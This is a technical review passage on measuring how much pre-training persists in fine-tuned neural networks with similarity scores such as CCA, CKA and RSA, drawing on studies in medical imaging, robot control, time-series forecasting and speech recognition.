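After two networks have both trained on the new data, a similarity score between them can show whether their different starting points still matter. Suppose one network starts from weights pre-trained on photographs, another starts from random weights, and both learn to read x-rays. If their score is below the seed baseline, which here is the score between two networks trained from different random starts, the choice of starting weights still affects the trained network. The score cannot isolate what pre-training contributed, because both networks have also learned from the x-rays.

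Pre-training may leave a trace in a network after fine-tuning without improving its performance, or help without leaving one. Kao and Lee measured all their similarity scores for BERT on proteins before fine-tuning, so the scores can't be used to test either possibility.

### Equal accuracy on retinas and chest x-rays

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested the common practice of starting medical networks from weights trained on ImageNet. They trained some networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and others on 223,000 chest x-rays to detect five conditions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

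On retinal images, ResNet-50 reached 96.4 per cent from a random start and 96.7 per cent from ImageNet weights. Inception-v3, another large convolutional network, reached 96.6 and 96.7 per cent. Four smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points from pre-training, and the smallest, with about a twentieth of ResNet-50's weights, reached 95.8 per cent from both starts. On chest x-rays, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's score for two of the five conditions and lowered it for three, mostly by less than the spread between runs.

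When trained on only 5,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 scored 94.6 per cent starting from ImageNet weights and 92.2 per cent starting from random weights. Two smaller networks gained only 0.3 and 0.1 points from ImageNet weights. Pre-training evidently helps most when a network is large relative to the amount of training data.

### Sampling channels and patches

Networks with equal accuracy can differ in their internal activity, so Raghu and colleagues compared the trained networks using a form of CCA they call "(SV)CCA". They refer readers to both the SVCCA and PWCCA papers for details but describe no projection weights. Their scores are therefore probably plain means of the canonical correlations and should not be attributed to projection weighting.

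Images this large cause a practical problem. In ResNet-50's first layer, one retinal photograph gives 294 × 294 positions, each with 64 channels (a channel is the output of one filter). Later layers have fewer positions and more channels. To give every layer a matrix of the same size, they used this procedure:

1. Choose a total number of positions, p, and a number of channels, d.
2. Take as many images as it takes for images × height × width to equal p.
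3. Sample d of the layer's channels and run CCA on the resulting p × d matrices.
4. Repeat with new samples of images and channels.

The fixed size would keep the chance score roughly constant from layer to layer if the rows were independent, but they aren't, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image. A single retinal photograph supplies 86,436 rows in the first layer, so the score there may be based on very few images. The paper doesn't give p or d.

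Sampling channels also makes scores hard to compare across layers. If d were 64, the sample would include every channel in the first layer but only a sixteenth of the 1,024 channels in the third block. Two wide layers that were exact linear copies of each other could then score well below 1, because the channels sampled from one might not be enough to reconstruct those sampled from the other. Sampling alone can therefore make scores fall with depth.

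In the top two stages, large networks started from ImageNet weights were noticeably less like randomly started ones than two randomly started networks were like each other. This gap was smaller in the smaller networks. The starting point hardly affected the accuracy of the two large networks, although its effect on their representations lasted through training.

### Two runs from the same ImageNet weights

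An appendix gives scores for each stage of ResNet-50 in two pairs of networks trained on the medical task. One pair started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in the random seed used for training. The other pair started from different random weights.

| Pair | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ImageNet weights | 0.865 | 0.559 | 0.421 | 0.343 | 0.313 |
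| Different random weights | 0.647 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.276 |

The gap shrinks from 0.218 in the first layer to 0.037 in the last block. Raghu and colleagues take this as further evidence that pre-training mostly affects the lowest layers and that fine-tuning changes the representations at the top.

But the pairs differ in two respects. The networks in one pair start from the same pre-trained weights, while those in the other start from different random weights. Two networks that start with the same weights will tend to stay similar whether or not those weights are pre-trained, particularly in layers that hardly change. Separating the effect of pre-training from that of shared starting weights takes four kinds of pair, and the paper has scores for only two of them.

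| First-layer score | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights | 0.865 | Not measured |
| Random weights | Not measured | 0.647 |

The simplest control would be to train ResNet-50 twice from the same random weights with different training seeds. If that pair also scored about 0.87 in the first layer, the gap of 0.218 would not be evidence about features learned from photographs. Neither the main paper nor the appendix includes this control.

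Even the lower figure of 0.647 could occur without any common learning. ResNet-50's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 numbers per patch. The formula for random linear layers gives an average canonical correlation of about 0.6 between two sets of 64 random filters if all 147 numbers vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in real images are alike, which would raise the average.

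### Large networks that barely move

In a second analysis, Raghu and colleagues compared each layer before and after training, both for networks that started from ImageNet weights and for networks that started from random weights. They treated the difference between the two similarity scores as a sign of feature reuse. Subtracting the random start's score is sensible, because a layer can stay the same without having any useful features to keep. Similarity to the starting state was clearly higher for ImageNet weights only in the lowest two layers or stages.

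The subtraction assumes that a random start would move as far as a pre-trained one if neither had useful features. That may be false if their weights differ in size. The networks for the retinal task were trained with Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the weights, and a step of a given length changes large weights proportionally less than small ones. A better baseline would be a random start with weights the same size as the pre-trained ones. The same paper uses such networks to study the speed of learning, but does not report how similar they remained to their starting states.

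For pairs of ResNet-50 networks, the similarity of their first layers before training predicted their similarity after training, with R-squared values of 0.75 and 0.84. One value is for pairs with two random starts and the other is for pairs with one random start and one set of ImageNet weights, though it is unclear from the paper which is which. Similarity before training therefore accounts for about three quarters or more of the variation in similarity afterwards, even when neither network started with learned features.

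This correlation is expected if a layer barely changes during training. If neither of two layers changed, their final score would equal their initial score. A first layer would also remain very similar to its starting state, whether it began with ImageNet filters or random ones. Neither the higher layers nor the small network that Raghu and colleagues examined showed the correlation.

Pictures of the filters are consistent with the scores. ResNet-50's first-layer filters looked much the same before and after training, whether they started pre-trained or random. The small network's filters changed more. Training erased some of its pre-trained Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle, and did not produce any from a random start.

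A large network can thus appear to reuse features because it has far more capacity than the task needs and can fit the data by adjusting its later layers. An intervention is needed to determine whether its first layer actually contains anything useful.

### Copying the size of the weights, or only the lowest layers

In the first of two kinds of intervention, Raghu and colleagues gave each layer random weights with the mean and variance of its ImageNet weights, as Lu and colleagues later did with GPT-2's weights. This Mean Var initialisation destroys every learned feature, but ResNet-50 still learned considerably faster than from an ordinary random start on retinal images and on four of the five chest conditions. Shuffling the pre-trained weights, which preserves their exact distribution, gave about the same speed. The benefit was smaller in small networks.

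The method also recovered some of the accuracy that pre-training adds when data are scarce. The table gives the AUC of ResNet-50 on retinas.

| Training images | Ordinary random start | Mean and variance of ImageNet weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, weights without any features produced 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pre-training. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, so the differences in the lower rows may be noise. Still, this is strong evidence that much of the advantage of pre-training in a large network can come from well-scaled weights. A similarity score could not have shown this, because the ImageNet network differs from an ordinary random start in both the size and the arrangement of its weights.

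The second intervention tests the arrangement of the weights. Raghu and colleagues copied ImageNet weights into the lowest layers of ResNet-50, up to a chosen depth, and left the rest random. They counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91 per cent on retinal images. Copying the first layer alone gave the largest gain in speed, even though each later block contains several layers. Copying further blocks brought diminishing gains.

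This supports the original conclusion from the similarity scores that useful reuse is concentrated near the input. When the researchers filled the first layer with Gabor filters computed from a formula and scaled to match the learned ones, the network trained as fast as it did with the pre-trained first layer. The benefit of that layer seems to come from its edge detectors, which don't have to be learned from photographs.

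The upper part of the pre-trained network was largely unnecessary. A network with ImageNet weights up to the second block, and half as many channels with random weights above it, matched full transfer in learning speed and accuracy. The same smaller network learned much more slowly when all its weights started out random.

These experiments mostly measure training speed, because final accuracy hardly differed when all the retinal data were used. The lower layers matter more to accuracy when training data are scarce. With 5,000 images, however, copying only the first layer raised the AUC from 92.2 to 92.9 per cent, while using all the ImageNet weights raised it to 94.6 per cent.

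### Different pre-trained starts in medical segmentation

A segmentation network labels every point in a scan, for example as liver or not liver. Its encoder extracts features, and its decoder turns them into labels. In *Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour (2020) trained such networks on three-dimensional scans and compared their layers using a weighted average of canonical correlations. They cite Morcos and colleagues for the weights, so this is PWCCA, although they describe the weights only as proportional to the variability that each direction explains.

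Their experiment includes one of the pairs missing from the ResNet-50 comparison. They trained ten networks from different random weights to outline the cortical plate, a layer of the developing brain, in fetal scans. They trained ten more on the same task, each starting from a different model pre-trained on data from newborns.

| Pair | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 | Decoder 3 |
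|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random starts | 0.247 | 0.358 | 0.405 | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.398 |
| Two pre-trained starts | 0.243 | 0.370 | 0.433 | 0.510 | 0.492 | 0.333 |
| One of each | 0.287 | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.597 | 0.636 | 0.534 |

The two groups were about equally varied. The difference between them was statistically significant only in the third encoder layer and the first decoder layer. In the first encoder layer, the scores were 0.247 and 0.243, a much smaller gap than ResNet-50's 0.218. This fits the suspicion that shared starting weights, rather than pre-training itself, made the two ImageNet runs so alike, but it does not prove it, because the architecture, the pre-training data and the task were all different.

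Karimi and colleagues also conclude that random and pre-trained starts form separate clusters, because the scores within each group are smaller than the scores between groups. This follows only if the scores are distances. Karimi and colleagues label them similarities, which would mean that networks from different groups are more alike than networks from the same group. The label is probably an error, because it would be odd for every network to resemble the other group more than its own. Early layers are also usually the most alike across networks, as they would be here if 0.247 were a distance. The comparison between the two groups holds whether the scores are distances or similarities.

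They then repeated the *Transfusion* calculation of feature reuse, which takes a pre-trained network's similarity to its initial state and subtracts the same measure for a randomly initialized network. The results depended heavily on the pre-training task.

| New task | Pre-training | Encoder 1 | Encoder 3 | Decoder 1 | Decoder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver in CT scans | Liver in MRI scans | 0.123 | 0.339 | 0.690 | 0.530 |
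| Liver in CT scans | Pancreas and spleen in CT scans | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.107 |
| Fetal cortical plate | Newborn cortical plate | 0.164 | 0.394 | 0.392 | 0.611 |
| Fetal cortical plate | Hippocampus | 0.120 | 0.305 | 0.239 | 0.224 |

When the organ stayed the same, the decoder changed far less from a pre-trained start than from a random one. Reuse therefore extended to later layers, whereas it had seemed confined to early layers when networks moved from photographs to medical images. This makes sense because the later layers of a network that has outlined livers in one kind of scan should be useful for outlining them in another.

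Further training tests give reason for caution about how much the decoder mattered. Fine-tuning only the last two layers of the network pre-trained on liver MRI gave an overlap score above 0.95 with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect. But training only the encoder, with the decoder fixed, worked equally well. A high reuse score shows that part of the network stayed the same, and here the network could have performed well with that part either fixed or free to change.

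Karimi and colleagues froze an encoder at its random initial weights and trained only the decoder. Overlap fell from 0.967 to 0.940 on livers, from 0.896 to 0.884 on the fetal cortical plate, and from 0.678 to 0.670 on brain lesions. An encoder can therefore support good performance without pre-training, even if its weights never change from their starting values.

### ImageNet and radiology networks that grow apart

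Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that two pre-trained networks became less alike after training on the same medical images. They fine-tuned two ResNet-50 networks on seven medical datasets of 480 to about 10,000 images. One network was pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a radiology collection of similar size.

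The comparison used the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations and followed the *Transfusion* sampling method, with 64 channels and about 20,000 positions, averaged over five samples. If the positions were independent, the chance score would be only about 0.05. However, positions in the same scan are correlated, and the early-layer samples cover few scans. The knee scans were 112 pixels wide, so the first layer has 56 × 56 positions per scan, and 20,000 positions come from about six scans, compared with about 1,250 in the last block. The scores for early layers could therefore depend a good deal on which scans were sampled.

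On the knee data, the ImageNet and RadImageNet networks were less alike after fine-tuning than before. They were also less alike than two untrained networks, and in the higher layers they resembled each other about as much as each resembled an untrained network. The other six datasets showed similar patterns. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that one or both networks may have memorised the small datasets, since Morcos and colleagues found that memorising networks diverge. This is possible, but the comparison includes no network known to be memorising. Two untrained networks can score higher than two trained ones because random layers share a lot of input structure that training can remove.

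The networks' predictions agreed more than their activity did. The study found that both networks were right or both were wrong about an image more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would be. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree in this way on 82 per cent of images if their mistakes were independent. Real classifiers are likely to exceed this baseline because any two competent ones tend to fail on the same blurred or ambiguous scans. The result shows that networks with dissimilar layers can make similar mistakes, but it does not show that they used the same evidence.

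Pre-training helped more here than in 2019, as expected with less data. ImageNet weights raised the AUC from 85.2 to 94.3 per cent on breast ultrasound and from 83.2 to 92.9 on tissue slides. On chest x-rays, where a random start reached 97.9, they added only 0.8 points.

Juodelyte and colleagues then checked whether the network changed least on the datasets where pre-training helped most, as the feature-reuse explanation would suggest. They found no such relationship in any layer, for either set of weights. Seven datasets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the gains are hard to compare because a task that is easy from a random start leaves little room for improvement. Still, the study does not support using before-and-after similarity to measure the benefit of pre-training.

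### Language models that learn to control simulated robots

The same measurement gives a different pattern when the new data differ much more from the pre-training data. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on recorded movements of simulated robots to choose actions based on earlier states, actions and rewards. Takagi did the same with a randomly initialized network and a Transformer pre-trained on images, and used linear CKA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning.

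After training on the new data, almost all of GPT-2's layers had low CKA with their initial states. The randomly initialized network's layers changed less, especially in its lower half. Treating this similarity as a measure of feature reuse would imply that GPT-2 reused less than the random network, which had no learned features to reuse.

Its weights, however, changed very little. Takagi points out that a Transformer passes activity forward through the residual stream, so a change in the early layers can alter activity in every later layer. The input layer may also help explain the change in activity. Robot states reached GPT-2 through a new layer with random initial weights, and as that layer learned, even unchanged later layers would receive different input.

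Language pre-training improved the final result on one of three robots, the one-legged Hopper, where GPT-2 scored 79.5 and the random start 67.7. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The other two robots showed no meaningful difference. The network pre-trained on images scored below 5 on all three, although its activity had also changed a great deal. On Hopper, the networks with the best and worst results therefore both had low CKA with their initial states.

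Takagi concludes that reusing representations does not explain GPT-2's success. This goes a little too far, because CKA could miss small directions that the network kept. Two interventions say more about what it did keep:

- When the networks saw only the current moment and no earlier ones, GPT-2 still scored 83.7 on Hopper, while the random start failed with −0.2. On the other two robots their final scores were nearly equal, but GPT-2 learned faster.
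- When Takagi replaced one block of a randomly initialised network with the corresponding block of GPT-2, learning on Hopper became faster for every block except the one numbered 1.

Takagi interprets the results to mean that language training provides something equivalent to context. The size of the weights could also explain them, as it could for ResNet-50, because a transplanted block keeps both the scale and the arrangement of its weights. Testing a block of shuffled GPT-2 weights would distinguish the two explanations. The analyses of the networks' internals also used a single seed, and the CKA scores came from 100 samples.

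### High CKA on time series

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) started from the opposite result, a high score between networks with different training histories. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, they trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, such as measurements taken at regular intervals. They divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and gave each bin a token. One copy of the model started from its pre-trained language weights and another from random weights.

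After training, Roger and colleagues fed both networks five artificial signals, including a sine wave and a square wave, and compared the networks at layer 13. The CKA between the network that started pre-trained and the one that started random ranged from 0.855 to 0.988. They conclude that the two had recovered nearly the same geometry, apart from rotation and scale.

The study reports no baseline CKA for comparison with these figures, whether for two untrained networks, a trained and an untrained network, two random starts or shuffled positions. Chance similarity is probably not the main problem, because trained layers concentrate their activity in far fewer directions than they have neurons, which lowers the CKA that two unrelated layers would have by chance. That CKA would be about 0.67 over some 500 positions if activity were spread evenly over all 1,024 neurons.

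The shared input is a greater concern. A sine wave with a period of 64 repeats eight times in the 512 positions, so the signal contains only 64 distinct phases arranged in a loop. Any two networks that place similar values close together could score high on such an input. When the researchers plotted two dimensions of the untrained network's activity, it looked unstructured, which suggests that the network would score lower, but the plot can't replace the missing score.

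Other results in the same study show how much CKA leaves out. For a sine wave, two principal components accounted for 72 to 73 per cent of the variance in the random start's layers, but only 25 to 41 per cent in the pre-trained network's. Effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a layer uses, averaged about 10 across the random start's layers and 27 across the pre-trained network's. PWCCA gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does, so it might well have given these networks a lower similarity score.

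The two networks also reached similar forecasting errors by step 4,096, so language training had little lasting benefit. It helped much more early on. After 128 steps of full fine-tuning, the pre-trained network's error on one standard measure was 49.5, compared with 151.8 for the randomly initialized network. Roger and colleagues found that the pre-trained network's gradients, the directions in which each example would push the weights, agreed across different time series from the first step, while the random network's gradients began to agree only after 64 to 256 steps.

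This explains the head start better than the final CKA could, because CKA was measured after the head start was over. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't fully separate the geometry of the pre-trained network from the statistics of its initial weights. The Mean Var method from 2019 would be an obvious way to do so.

### Traces of a forgotten language

Children adopted from abroad can lose their first language completely and still relearn its sounds faster than other people. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in speech recognition networks. For example, they trained a network on German, then switched it abruptly to French. Its accuracy at predicting German fell to 25.9 per cent, about what it could achieve without usable audio. Its accuracy on French reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a network trained only on French.

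To look for traces of German, they played 500 German recordings to each network and compared the networks by RSA, the method from the visual-cortex study, using cosine similarities and a rank correlation. The baseline was the score between a German-only network and a French-only one. The topline was the score between two networks trained on the same language from different random weights. The trace is the distance above the baseline as a share of the distance between the two:

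trace = (score − baseline) / (topline − baseline)

A trace of 0 means that the switched network resembles a German network no more than a French network does, and a trace of 1 means that it resembles one as much as another German network would. This is a better use of a seed baseline than comparing two raw scores, because both ends of the scale have a meaning. The same scale would suit PWCCA. If all the networks have layers of the same width and receive the same inputs, the chance score and much of the similarity due to shared input should appear in both the baseline and the topline. A baseline taken from trained networks is also safer to subtract than one taken from untrained networks, whose shared structure may be of a different kind.

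The scale becomes unstable when baseline and topline are close together, so Plantinga and colleagues divided by 1 − baseline instead when they varied the length of the first training phase. With a baseline of 0.60, a topline of 0.80 and a score of 0.616, for example, the trace is 8 per cent by the first formula and 4 per cent by the second, so percentages from the two experiments are not comparable.

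In the lowest four of twelve encoder layers, the trace of German levelled off at a small 8.3 per cent (confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7) as French training continued. The higher layers retained almost nothing. But a control network trained on English and then French, but never on German, showed a trace of 6.3 per cent (2.4 to 10.2). Most of the similarity could therefore come from having learned a related language, or from having switched languages at all. The researchers accept that RSA alone can't isolate the effect of German.

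When trained on German again, the networks that had once known it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than French-only networks, and 12.8 per cent fewer than the English–French controls. The intervals around both figures lie well above zero. Early exposure to German thus had a lasting effect specific to German, even though the similarity scores of the two switched groups overlapped.

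The researchers located the effect by exchanging layers between the switched and French-only networks, letting the networks adjust briefly to the new layers, and then training them on German. Exchanging the lowest four layers consistently left the smallest difference in relearning speed. These were also the layers with the representational trace, so in this case the similarity scores had correctly indicated where the effect was.
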